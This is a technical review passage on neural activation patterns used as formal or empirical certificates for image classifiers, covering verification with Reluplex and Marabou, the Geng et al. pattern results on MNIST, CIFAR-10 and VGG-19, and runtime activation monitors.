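Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used a learning algorithm to propose activation patterns and a verifier to check them. The algorithm builds a decision tree in which each step tests whether a particular neuron in a chosen layer is on. It picks tests that separate inputs with different predictions, and each path through the tree is an activation pattern.

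One illustration uses five inputs and a layer with two neurons. Two inputs produce the states (on, off), and both get class 1. Two others produce (on, on), but only one of them gets class 1. The last input produces (off, on) and gets class 2. In these data only (on, off) always leads to class 1, so it becomes a candidate for a proof.

The verifier, Reluplex, starts with the candidate patterns that the most inputs follow. If it finds a counterexample, the program makes the pattern stricter by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all known inputs that follow the pattern. If the proof still fails, the program requires the whole layer to match the states produced by one input. If that fails too, the program discards the pattern.

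Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. In the fifth of the six layers, 109,417 inputs followed a pattern for "clear of conflict". Reluplex could prove the pattern only after two rounds of strengthening, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proof then took less than five minutes. The researchers do not report how many inputs follow the stricter pattern.

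Other proved patterns fix the neurons in the earlier layers. The inputs that follow such a pattern form a single convex region, which is easier to analyze but usually much smaller. Covering 5,532 of the known followers required 3,600 of these patterns, and each took about a minute to prove. On a small MNIST network, half of the 22 patterns of this kind had fewer than 20 followers among the 60,000 training images.

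Convex regions have the advantage that people can read them. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to find a box inside each of the 3,600 regions. One box shows that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 39,688 to 60,760 feet away, almost directly to one side and flying in the opposite direction, and both aircraft's speeds are within certain ranges.

### From a pattern to a ball

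An input can follow a proved pattern even though a small change to it would change the prediction. For example, (0.26, 0) follows (either, either, on), but (0.25, 0) gets class B. To show that the prediction is stable, one must also prove that the whole ball around the input follows the pattern.

It can be easy to prove that every input in a region follows the pattern. In the ball of radius 0.34 around (0.6, 0), x1 is at least 0.26, so the sum for h3 is at least 0.01 and h3 is always on. Every input in the ball therefore follows the proved pattern and gets class A. Interval bounds on the score fail for any radius of 0.21 or more, but here an interval bound on h3 is enough.

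Gopinath and colleagues used the same two steps to speed up proofs about the aircraft network. They proved that every input in a given set follows the pattern and that the pattern implies the advisory. The first proof involves only the layers up to the pattern. For one property this took 7 minutes, not counting the time needed to learn the pattern, while Reluplex alone took 31 minutes. For two other properties no pattern covered the whole input set, so they divided it into many pieces and ran the jobs in parallel. The longest job for one property took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while Reluplex alone had timed out after 12 hours. For the other, the longest job took 1 hour and 30 minutes, while Reluplex alone had taken 5 hours. These times are for single jobs, so they don't show how much total computation the method saved.

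### The Prophecy tool

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns the patterns automatically and calls Marabou to prove them. The patterns can also include thresholds, such as requiring a neuron's value to be greater than 0.7.

The tool's proofs don't necessarily cover every input that follows a pattern. For each pixel, the tool records the lowest and highest values among the known inputs that follow the pattern, and Marabou checks only inputs within those limits. The tool limits the values in the pattern's layer in the same way. A new image that follows the pattern but has one pixel outside its range therefore has no certificate. If the proof fails, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of a single example, and if that fails too, it also fixes the input to that example. This last attempt always succeeds, but it only confirms the label the network already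 gave that example.

In an MNIST example, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a pattern for the digit 5 that covers 78% of the 5s in the test set. However, the pattern's layer has ten neurons, which appear to be the ten class scores. The pattern requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the nine other digits to be below 1,800. The limit for the remaining digit, 9, is 2,664, so Marabou would only have had to prove that 5 scores higher than 9. The 2019 paper had already warned that patterns close to the output can be uninteresting.

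A pattern for the digit 2 in the previous layer was harder to prove and covers only 18% of the 2s. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

Gopinath and colleagues also learned patterns from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to predict whether it would classify an image correctly. They tested these patterns but did not prove them. For one pattern that predicted correct classification, CLIP correctly classified all the training images that matched the pattern but only 67% of the matching test images.

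### Counting the neurons that agree

Geng and colleagues (2022) find patterns in a simpler way. For each neuron, they compute the share of a class's training images that switch it on. If that share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off. Otherwise the neuron may be on or off. The threshold δ must be above 0.5, or the same neuron could qualify as both on and off.

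One of their examples has six neurons and ten points of a class called "red".

| Points | Neuron states |
|---|---|
| 7 | on, on, off, off, on, off |
| 2 | off, on, off, off, on, off |
| 1 | on, on, off, off, on, on |

With δ = 1, the pattern is (either, on, off, off, on, either), and all ten points follow it. (The published version swaps two of these states.) With δ = 0.8, the pattern also fixes the first neuron, which is on for eight of the ten points, and the last, which is off for nine. Only seven points follow this whole pattern, fewer than 80%, because the threshold applies to each neuron separately and the exceptions add up.

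On MNIST, the patterns fix hundreds of neurons, so the choice of δ has a large effect. The published counts for the ten digits add up to the following totals for the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Followers from the right class | Followers from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 removes almost nine tenths of the inputs from other classes that follow the pattern, but also a fifth of those from the right class. Below 0.99, coverage falls sharply, and few inputs from other classes are left to remove.

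### Three properties to prove

These counts describe only test images. For a formal certificate, a verifier has to prove that every input following the pattern gets the class's label. Geng and colleagues also consider a weaker property, that the label holds for every input that follows the pattern and lies in a given perturbation ball. A third property is that no input follows the patterns of two different classes.

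The pattern (either, either, off) for class B shows how these properties differ. It can't overlap with (either, either, on), because h3 is never on and off at once. But the pattern alone doesn't guarantee class B, because the input (0, 1) follows it and gets class A. The ball of radius 0.25 around (0.1, 0) doesn't guarantee class B either, because it contains (0.3, 0), which gets class A. Every input in the ball that also follows the pattern does get class B. For these inputs, x1 is at most 0.25 because h3 is off, and x2 lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Then h1 + h2 is at most 0.5, so the score is at most zero.

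At δ = 1.0, Geng and colleagues could construct, for every pair of digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns. The network gives such an input only one label, so at least one of the two patterns does not guarantee its digit. This holds for all 45 pairs, so at most one of the ten patterns can be provable. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows more than one pattern. For some pairs this was immediate, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. They used Marabou to prove the rest.

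### Results on MNIST

The main result concerns the digit 1 and a network with four layers of 256 neurons. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to check, for each of the nine other digits, whether the network classifies any input in the set as that digit instead of 1. They allowed ten minutes per query and started with the ball of radius 0.2 around one image.

| Input set | Digits ruled out | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
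|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same ball, inputs following the pattern at δ = 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same ball, inputs following the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole input space, inputs following the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row makes this a proved pattern. Every possible image that follows it gets the label 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 (84%) follow it. The proof was feasible because the pattern fixes about 745 of the 1,024 neurons, which left Marabou far fewer cases to check.

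Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. For other digits, they combined patterns with balls around images that were known to have counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, they proved the label for all seven images they tried at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The exception was an image of a 9, where Marabou found a counterexample that follows the pattern for 9 but is labeled 4. Marabou also timed out on five other digits. Following the pattern for 9 is therefore not a formal certificate, although they found that pattern in the same way as the one for 1.

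If an image of another class follows a proved pattern, the network provably gives it a different label from the dataset's. Geng and colleagues say that the 7 in the earlier example follows their proved pattern for the digit 1, but by their own counts, no test image of another digit follows that pattern at δ = 0.99. The 7 may be one of the eight that do at δ = 1.0, but that looser pattern has counterexamples.

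### Results on CIFAR-10

The results on color photographs are much weaker. Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons and seven images known to have counterexamples. No patterns exist at δ = 1.0, so they tried three lower values. The table shows for how many of the seven images the proof succeeded.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
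| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 63 attempts, 29 ended in a proof, 30 in a counterexample and 4 in a timeout. One image had a counterexample in all nine settings. Geng and colleagues emphasize the three successes at a radius of 0.12, ten times the smallest radius.

Each successful proof applies only within a ball and rules out only one wrong class, the next in the dataset's numbering, leaving the other eight unchecked. Geng and colleagues do not report how many CIFAR-10 images follow these patterns. If coverage falls as quickly as on MNIST, where only 8% of test images follow their class's pattern at δ = 0.90, the patterns that work best in the table may be of little use for new images.

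### Finding a minimal pattern

Counting keeps every neuron that behaves consistently, even if the proof would work without it, just as (on, on, on) fixes two unnecessary neurons in the small network. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove unnecessary neurons from the pattern in *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (NAP stands for neural activation pattern). They call a proved pattern minimal if loosening it any further makes it unprovable. A network can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

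Their most thorough algorithm, Coarsen, starts with a proved pattern and goes through its neurons one at a time. It changes each neuron to "either", calls the verifier, and keeps the change only if the looser pattern can still be proved. Starting from (on, on, on), it changes h1 and h2 to "either" but has to leave h3 on. One pass is enough because a neuron that the proof needs will still be needed when the pattern becomes looser. Coarsen calls the verifier once per neuron, so with 745 neurons and a limit of five minutes per call, it could take up to 62 hours. If a call times out, Coarsen leaves the neuron as it was, so the result may not be minimal.

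StochCoarsen tries to free many neurons at once by keeping each neuron with probability θ, freeing the rest and calling the verifier. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm continues from the smaller pattern. Otherwise, it draws a new sample. If the proof needs s neurons, the algorithm keeps all of them with probability θ^s. Geng and colleagues recommend θ = e^(−1/s), which makes this probability about 37% for any s. A higher θ succeeds more often but frees fewer neurons each time. Since s is not known in advance, the algorithm can lower θ after a success and raise it after a failure.

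OptAdvPrune uses attacks to estimate which neurons must stay fixed in a proved pattern. Because the pattern is proved, any counterexample that an attack finds must differ from it in at least one neuron. The algorithm fixes every neuron in which some counterexample differs, frees the rest and runs the verifier on the result. In the small network, the counterexample (0.1, 0) has the states (on, on, off) and differs from (on, on, on) only in h3. The algorithm then proposes (either, either, on), which the verifier proves in one call. But if the attack also found (−0.5, 0), which switches off all three neurons, the algorithm would keep all three fixed.

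Geng and colleagues compared the algorithms on a breast-cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and on the four-layer MNIST network. In each cell of the table, the breast-cancer figures are for classes 0 and 1, and the MNIST figures are for the digits 0, 1 and 4.

| Data | Method | Neurons kept | Verifier calls | Coverage of test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Counting, δ = 0.95 | 102, 93 | 1, 1 | 81.40%, 80.28% |
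| Breast cancer | Coarsen | 31, 32 | 102, 93 | 95.35%, 94.37% |
| Breast cancer | StochCoarsen | 42, 45 | 47, 41 | 92.34%, 91.52% |
| Breast cancer | OptAdvPrune | 61, 54 | 1, 3 | 89.37%, 87.28% |
| MNIST | Counting, δ = 0.99 | 751, 745, 712 | 1, 1, 1 | 71.51%, 70.11%, 75.24% |
| MNIST | Coarsen | 480, 491, 506 | 751, 745, 712 | 98.78%, 98.59%, 97.45% |
| MNIST | StochCoarsen | 532, 559, 562 | 33, 27, 25 | 93.01%, 93.68%, 93.64% |
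| MNIST | OptAdvPrune | 618, 630, 699 | 15, 18, 21 | 81.32%, 85.51%, 84.12% |

Coarsen frees about two thirds of the fixed neurons in the breast-cancer network and about a third in the MNIST network. On MNIST, StochCoarsen gets most of the gain in coverage with less than 5% of the calls. That is too few to have tested each remaining neuron, so its patterns may not be minimal.

On MNIST, the minimal pattern for the digit 1 covers almost as many test images as the pattern Geng and colleagues found in 2022 at δ = 1.0, which covered 99% but had counterexamples. Choosing neurons because they are necessary for the proof apparently works much better than choosing them because they are consistent. But Geng and colleagues count a proof as successful even if it applies only within a ball, and they do not specify which kind of proof they obtained for each pattern. If some of the proofs are restricted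 to balls, the coverage figures overstate how many test images have a certificate.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the two papers give different starting points. For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 on the same network, the 2022 paper reports a coverage of 84% and the 2024 paper 70.11%. The 2024 figure does not match a whole number of the 1,135 test images, since 795 would be 70.04% and 796 would be 70.13%. It may be an error or refer to a different set of images. The 2022 figure is safer to use because it comes with a count, 959. The 2024 paper's figures for the remaining digits are even less reliable, because several of them exactly repeat those for 0, 1 and 4.

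Geng and colleagues also estimate that the regions covered by the minimal MNIST patterns are between a million and a billion times larger in volume than those covered by the original patterns. Because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, a billionfold increase in volume requires each pixel's range to grow by only about 2.7%.

Higher coverage is not always better, because a looser pattern can also admit more images that the network gets wrong. When δ was raised from 0.99 to 1.0, the number of images from other classes that followed the pattern rose from 24 to 208. Geng and colleagues do not report this number for the minimal patterns. In the extreme case, a region defined as all inputs that the network labels 1 would cover every correctly classified 1 and need no proof, but knowing that an input is in it would tell us nothing beyond the prediction.

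OptAdvPrune can also return its estimate without running the verifier. Geng and colleagues used it this way to obtain patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier for which they could not get proofs.

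## Using an activation pattern that has not been proved

Geng and colleagues proved their pattern for the digit 1 on a network of 1,024 neurons. They considered such proofs impossible in 2024 for VGG-19, a much larger photograph classifier, so they tested its patterns with attacks instead. They based their claim about empirical certificates on the result.

Verifiers have improved since then, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties of VGG-16, a similar network. But those properties cover only limited changes to particular images, while a pattern can cover inputs anywhere in the input space. The strictest VGG-19 pattern also leaves more than 6,000 neurons free to be on or off. A proof is probably still infeasible, so the evidence from attacks matters.

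### The VGG-19 experiment

VGG-19 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its convolutional layers extract features from small patches of the image, and its fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, turn these features into class scores. Geng and colleagues computed patterns only for the fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons, and only for the five largest classes. Each class has about 1,000 training images and 350 test images.

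Geng and colleagues built two patterns for each class. They made the baseline pattern by counting neuron states, and the second by pruning the baseline with OptAdvPrune, which uses attacks to choose the neurons to keep. They call the pruned pattern minimal, but without a verifier its minimality is only an estimate. The table, from their conference paper, shows how many neurons each pattern fixes and what share of the class's test images follow it.

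| Class | Baseline: neurons fixed | Baseline: coverage | Pruned: neurons fixed | Pruned: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978 | 39.42% | 1,863 | 39.42% |
| Labrador retriever | 691 | 39.61% | 661 | 41.28% |
| Acorn squash | 1,003 | 29.23% | 823 | 25.68% |
| Confectionery | 878 | 33.84% | 845 | 23.07% |
| Stone wall | 971 | 31.54% | 865 | 39.61% |

The reported coverage falls after pruning for acorn squash and confectionery. Pruning only removes conditions, so every image that follows the baseline pattern also follows the pruned one, and coverage on the same images can't fall. Some of these figures must be wrong or refer to different sets of images.

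Geng and colleagues attacked images that the network classified correctly and that followed their class's pattern. On average, about 40% of a class's training images follow its pattern. From each image they attacked, they made 100 different images that the network misclassified, using projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. (The paper is unclear about whether they made 100 per image in total or 100 with each attack.) None of the altered images followed the baseline pattern or the pruned one.

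If the experiment used every training image that qualified, it tested nearly 200,000 attacked images. Neither paper gives the number of images tested, the size of the permitted changes or the number of steps in each search. Both papers report the same experiment, but the 2024 paper describes the result as "indicating" that the patterns are effective, and the 2025 version describes it as "confirming" this.

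### The argument

Geng and colleagues do not spell out how this result makes a pattern a certificate, but the argument seems to be the following:

1. Inputs of the same class share an activation pattern.
2. Misclassified inputs break the pattern.
3. What held for the tested inputs also holds for new ones.
4. Therefore, following the pattern is evidence that a prediction is safe.

### Do inputs of the same class share a pattern?

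On MNIST, 78% of the test images followed their digit's pattern at the threshold δ = 0.99. On VGG-19, only 35% of test images on average followed the baseline pattern for their class.

Low coverage means the certificate is available less often, but does not make it less reliable when it is available. A system can treat a mismatch as a reason for caution and pass the image to a person or a second classifier. This works well where a fallback is easy to provide. A service that sorts wildlife photographs could have people label two thirds of them and still save a third of the work, but a car could not hand control to its driver for two out of every three camera images.

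Looser patterns, which fix fewer neurons, would cover more images. Geng and colleagues also list patterns chosen by a gradient-based method. These fix only 256 to 611 neurons and cover between 44% and 87% of the test images. Geng and colleagues report attack results only for the baseline and pruned patterns, so it is unclear whether the looser ones would also have excluded every attacked image.

### Do misclassified inputs break the pattern?

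About 60% of the images in the pattern's own class don't match it, so it will exclude many other images too. This does not fully explain the result, because the attacks started from images that did match the pattern, and every attacked version stopped matching it. But they might have stopped matching because the images changed at all, not because the label became wrong.

A harmless change to an image can easily break a strict pattern. If camera noise, for example, gave each fixed neuron a 0.5% chance of switching its state, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,978 neurons in the box turtle pattern kept their states would be 0.995^1978, or about 1 in 20,000. For the 661 neurons in the pruned labrador pattern, it would still be less than 4%. Real neurons do not switch independently, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. Ruling it out would require altering the same images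 by the same amount without changing their labels, and counting how many still follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues do not report such a control.

The pruned patterns have an additional problem, because OptAdvPrune selects their neurons using projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the same attacks used in the test. An attacked image that breaks the baseline pattern differs from that pattern in at least one fixed neuron. OptAdvPrune keeps every such neuron, so the pruned pattern excludes that image too. Success is therefore guaranteed on images used in the selection and unsurprising on new images made with the same attacks.

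This objection doesn't apply to the baseline patterns, because Geng and colleagues built them by counting neuron states on ordinary training images, without using any attacks. No attacked image followed these patterns either. The baseline result is therefore the better evidence, and the pruned patterns add little to it.

A more serious weakness is that Geng and colleagues report no attack designed to keep the image within the pattern. Both of their attacks, as usually run, search for a wrong label and ignore the pattern. Such a test can be very misleading, as the broken defenses described earlier show.

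The three-neuron network shows the difference. Suppose somebody adopted the loose pattern (on, on, either) for class A. The input (0.3, 0.15) follows it and gets class A with a score of 0.15. Projected gradient descent, with a radius of 0.2 and two steps of 0.1, lowers x1 to 0.1 and leaves x2 unchanged. At (0.1, 0.15) the score is −0.25, which means class B, and h2 is now off. The label is wrong, but the input no longer follows the pattern, so the pattern appears to work. But after the first step the search was at (0.2, 0.15), where the score is −0.1 and both h1 and h2 are on. That input gets the wrong label and still follows the pattern, so an attack that checked the pattern would have kept it as a counterexample.

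Geng and colleagues had found failures of this kind in 2022. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, Marabou searched each ball for misclassified inputs that followed the pattern, and at δ = 0.99 it found one in 13 of 21 attempts. They had chosen images known to have counterexamples, so this is not a typical failure rate, but it shows that a search that takes the pattern into account can find misclassified inputs that follow a pattern made by counting.

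Geng and colleagues point out that a large ball also contains "garbage" images, which no longer look like any class. A garbage counterexample may be a reason to refine the pattern rather than a realistic danger. But five of the 30 counterexamples across all the CIFAR-10 settings came from the smallest ball, with a radius of 0.012. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about three of 256 brightness levels, too little to turn a recognizable photograph into garbage.

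Large image classifiers give further reason for doubt. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), which reviews work by Sabour and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) both report that two images with very different content can produce similar or even nearly identical activations inside a network. When the activations are nearly identical, most neurons are also in the same on or off state for both images, because only neurons close to zero are likely to differ.

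This does not prove that an attack on the VGG-19 patterns would succeed. An input must match every fixed neuron, so a single mismatch would exclude it. But a pattern does not specify how strongly a neuron responds, and each of these patterns leaves at least three quarters of the 8,192 neurons free. An attacker therefore has fewer quantities to control than if they had to reproduce every activation.

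A possible reply is that images of this kind need added noise that is "very unlikely to occur in natural images", as *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes. This is reassuring if the only concern is accidental errors. It doesn't help against attackers, who add the noise on purpose, and Geng and colleagues present the patterns as a defense against them.

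### Which class's pattern must the input break?

When a classifier is in use, nobody knows the true class of a new image, so a system can only look up the pattern of the class the network predicts. If an attacker alters a photograph of a turtle so that the network classifies it as a labrador, the system compares the photograph with the labrador pattern.

Geng and colleagues appear to have made a different comparison. They selected images that followed "the respective NAP", the pattern of the image's own class, and then checked the attacked versions against "the respective NAPs". This probably means that they compared an attacked image of a turtle with the turtle pattern. They had patterns for only five of the 1,000 classes, so most wrong labels would have had no pattern to check.

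The choice matters even in the three-neuron network. Suppose that (0.3, 0) belongs to class A. The network classifies it correctly, and the input follows the proved pattern for A, (either, either, on). An attacker then lowers x1 by 0.1. At (0.2, 0), the score is −0.1, the label is B, and h3 is off. Like the attacked photographs, this input breaks the pattern for its true class. But it follows the pattern for class B, (either, either, off), so a system that checked the predicted class's pattern would accept it.

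The experiment therefore tests whether every input that follows the turtle pattern gets the label "turtle". An attacked turtle image that got another label but still followed the pattern would be a counterexample, and the search found none. But a user needs to know whether an image that follows the pattern and gets the label "turtle" really shows a turtle. Testing this requires attacking images of other things until the network labels them "turtle", then checking whether they follow the turtle pattern.

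Strict patterns might do well in this test too. Only about two fifths of real turtles follow the turtle pattern, and an altered labrador might follow it even less often. But attacks can make an image resemble its new class internally. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances between images in the last convolutional layer of several networks. Many attacked images were far from real images of their original class, which fits what Geng and colleagues observed, but the great majority had also moved close to real images of the attack's target class. These results are for distances rather than on and off states, so they don't establish how often attacked images follow the new class's pattern. They do show that an image that breaks its old class's pattern won't necessarily break the new one's.

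### Does the result hold for new inputs?

Geng and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images that followed the pattern. This was reasonable for their question, because if an image already broke the pattern before the attack, breaking it afterward would not show that the attack had any effect. But the restriction leaves out two kinds of input that a system would receive in use.

For most users, mistakes on unaltered photographs are more common than attacks, and they may produce quite different activation patterns from attacks. A photograph of a tortoise that the network calls a box turtle may switch on many of the same neurons as one of a real box turtle, because the animals look alike. The attack experiment does not measure how often this happens.

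The other is an attacked image whose original did not follow its class's pattern. About 60% of the training images in these five classes don't follow their class's pattern. An attacker can start from any photograph and has no reason to prefer one that follows a pattern.

The attacked images also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. Each group of 100 comes from a single photograph, and the same two methods produced all of them, so they are likely to fail in similar ways. A much smaller set of images with more classes and a wider variety of attacks would support the conclusion better.

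The evidence is better for ordinary handwritten digits. In the counts of MNIST test images by Geng and colleagues, given earlier, images that followed the pattern of a digit other than their own made up 0.3% of all matches at δ = 0.99 and 2.1% at δ = 1.00. These numbers are upper limits on the errors a system would accept, because the network may have labeled some of these images correctly, and the system would then have checked a different pattern. The test images were not used to build the patterns, so the numbers support a prediction about similar digits, but they do not apply to photographs or attacks.

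### The visual evidence

Geng and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to argue that the VGG-19 patterns are meaningful. Grad-CAM computes how a class score would respond to small changes in the outputs of the last convolutional layer, then displays the result as a heat map showing which parts of the image most affect the score. Geng and colleagues made one map with the full network and others after masking, in the fully connected layers, every neuron that a pattern does not fix.

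The full network and both patterns of the image's own class gave nearly identical maps, although the patterns fix only 8% to 24% of these neurons. With the pattern of another class, the map highlighted different parts of the image. Geng and colleagues checked the maps with standard tests designed to detect heat maps that do not depend on what the network has learned.

This is fair evidence that the fixed neurons carry much of the information the network uses to recognize these images. The comparison with other classes strengthens the evidence by suggesting that an arbitrary set of neurons would not work. But Geng and colleagues also mention selected neurons that seemed to contribute little to the highlighted parts, so the match is imperfect.

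They also say that the maps support two of the properties a verifier would have to prove. One is that every input following the pattern gets the class's label. A heat map cannot show this, because it only describes how the network responds near one image. A network can rely on the turtle's shell in an ordinary photograph and still give the label "labrador" to an altered photograph that produces the same neuron states.

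The other property is that no input follows the patterns of two classes. The 2025 paper infers this from maps that highlight distinct regions for different classes, but those regions are parts of a picture, such as a shell or the grass around it, not sets of inputs. The maps for two patterns can highlight different parts of one photograph even if another photograph follows both patterns. The way to test the property is to search for an input that follows both patterns, as Geng and colleagues did on MNIST.

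### What the result would need to count as a certificate

The most useful number would be the error rate among accepted inputs, which are those that follow the predicted class's pattern. It should be compared with the network's ordinary error rate. Suppose the network labels 1,000 photographs "box turtle" and 100 of these labels are wrong. If 360 of the correctly labeled photographs and 5 of the wrongly labeled ones follow the pattern, the error rate is 1.4% among accepted photographs, compared with 10% among all 1,000. If 40 of the wrongly labeled ones followed it instead of 5, the error rate among accepted photographs would also be 10%, and following the pattern would be no evidence that a label is correct.

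The error rate among accepted images needs to come with the rejection rate on clean held-out images (unaltered images not used to build or adjust the pattern), because a pattern could achieve a low error rate by accepting almost nothing. The VGG-19 coverage figures imply rejection rates between 59% and 77%, although the table has inconsistencies. Geng and colleagues do not report the error rate among accepted images for that network.

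If attackers are a concern, the pattern also needs adaptive testing. One attack should start from any image, whether or not the pattern covers it, and search for a version that gets a wrong label and follows the wrong class's pattern. Another should start from an accepted image and try to change its label without breaking the original class's pattern, to test whether the prediction is stable. Testers should freeze the pattern before running either attack, and confirm that the search can find planted examples before interpreting a failed search.

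None of this requires a verifier. Counting errors among accepted images takes one run of the network per image, and an adaptive attack takes about as much computation as the attacks that Geng and colleagues already ran. Designing the attack is harder, because it must handle hundreds of on and off conditions at once, and a neuron that is off passes on no gradient that the search could use to switch it on. An attack that ignored this difficulty could fail even if many misclassified images followed the pattern.

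## How activation monitors perform in use

Runtime monitors check each input or its activations while a network is in use, and either accept the prediction or raise an alarm. Researchers have published figures on how many mistakes an activation check catches and how many correct predictions it rejects for smaller networks, but not for VGG-19. Most of this research concerns ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, not attacks.

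### Stored on-off patterns

Geng and colleagues summarize each class in one pattern and leave inconsistent neurons free. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had earlier built a monitor that stores every pattern a class produces. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they record which neurons in a layer near the output are on, and add this pattern to the set for the image's class. In use, the monitor looks up the set for the class that the network predicts. It raises an alarm if the new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than γ neurons. (The number of neurons in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.)

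Suppose that the training inputs of class A in the three-neuron network produced only the patterns (on, on, on) and (on, off, off). The input (0, −1) also gets class A, but its pattern is (off, on, off), which differs from each stored pattern in two neurons. With γ = 0 or γ = 1, the monitor raises an alarm. With γ = 2, it accepts the input, but it also accepts every other possible pattern, so it can never raise an alarm. In a larger layer, the same γ accepts a smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, the monitor accepts 821 patterns for each stored one, out of about a trillion.

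Cheng and colleagues tested this by monitoring the last hidden layer, which has 40 neurons, of an MNIST network that classifies 98.81% of the validation images correctly. The following numbers are their percentages converted to counts per 1,000 predictions, of which 11.9 are wrong.

| Tolerance γ | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Alarms | False alarms | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
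| 0 | 923.4 | 3.7 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 979.9 | 7.5 | 20.1 | 15.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 994.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 16% |

At γ = 0, the error rate among accepted predictions falls from 1.19% to 0.40%, but about nine in ten alarms are false. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that almost a third of the alarms are real errors at γ = 2. However, at that setting the monitor misses five out of six errors, and the error rate among accepted predictions is still 1.01%.

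The second test used German traffic signs and a network with 96.73% accuracy. The monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. At γ = 0 it raised an alarm for 32.92% of the images, and 10.13% of those images were misclassified. At γ = 3 it raised an alarm for 4.58%, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. If the test used about 240 images, as these percentages suggest, the higher tolerance reduced the false alarms from 71 to 5 and the detected errors from 8 to 6. This is a much better tradeoff than on MNIST, but it is based on a few errors for a single sign.

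### Boxes around neuron values

On and off states don't show how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, therefore use the neurons' values. For each class, they record the values in a layer for every correctly classified training image and group images with similar values into clusters. Each neuron's lowest and highest values within a cluster define a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new input's values lie inside at least one box for the predicted class. If it watches several layers, the values must meet this condition in every layer.

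The clusters matter because a single box around scattered values is mostly empty space, where an unfamiliar input's values can fall without raising an alarm. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates this with two neurons and five training inputs. Three inputs produce (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), and the other two produce (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). Separate boxes around these two groups cover an eighth of the area of one box around all five points.

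Henzinger and colleagues tested whether their monitor detects classes that the network has never seen. They trained networks on some of the classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, then showed each network test images from all the classes in its dataset. They present the detection and false-alarm rates as bar charts without exact figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to state. For MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms on the test images, but larger boxes may also miss more of the unknown digits.

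Boxes are also fast to check. On MNIST, the box monitor checked four layers for 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The monitor with stored patterns took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84.

Wu and colleagues tested box monitors for a digit-classifying network on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which were not part of the network's training data. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures when the boxes were large. Smaller boxes caught more of them for most digits but made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit network and often the fourth from last for a network that classifies clothing. Wu and colleagues know of no general rule for predicting which layer will work best. Engineers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to tune such a monitor,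 but the inputs that cause trouble later may be quite different from those examples.

### Monitors that tolerate small changes

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that activation monitors raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, where the light changes slightly during the day. To address this, Cheng builds the monitor to allow for small input changes. For each training image, the method uses the same interval bounds as verifiers to compute the lowest and highest value each neuron could take if every input coordinate changed by up to Δ. A box monitor then widens its boxes to include these limits, and an on-off monitor stores "either" for each neuron that could be on or off.

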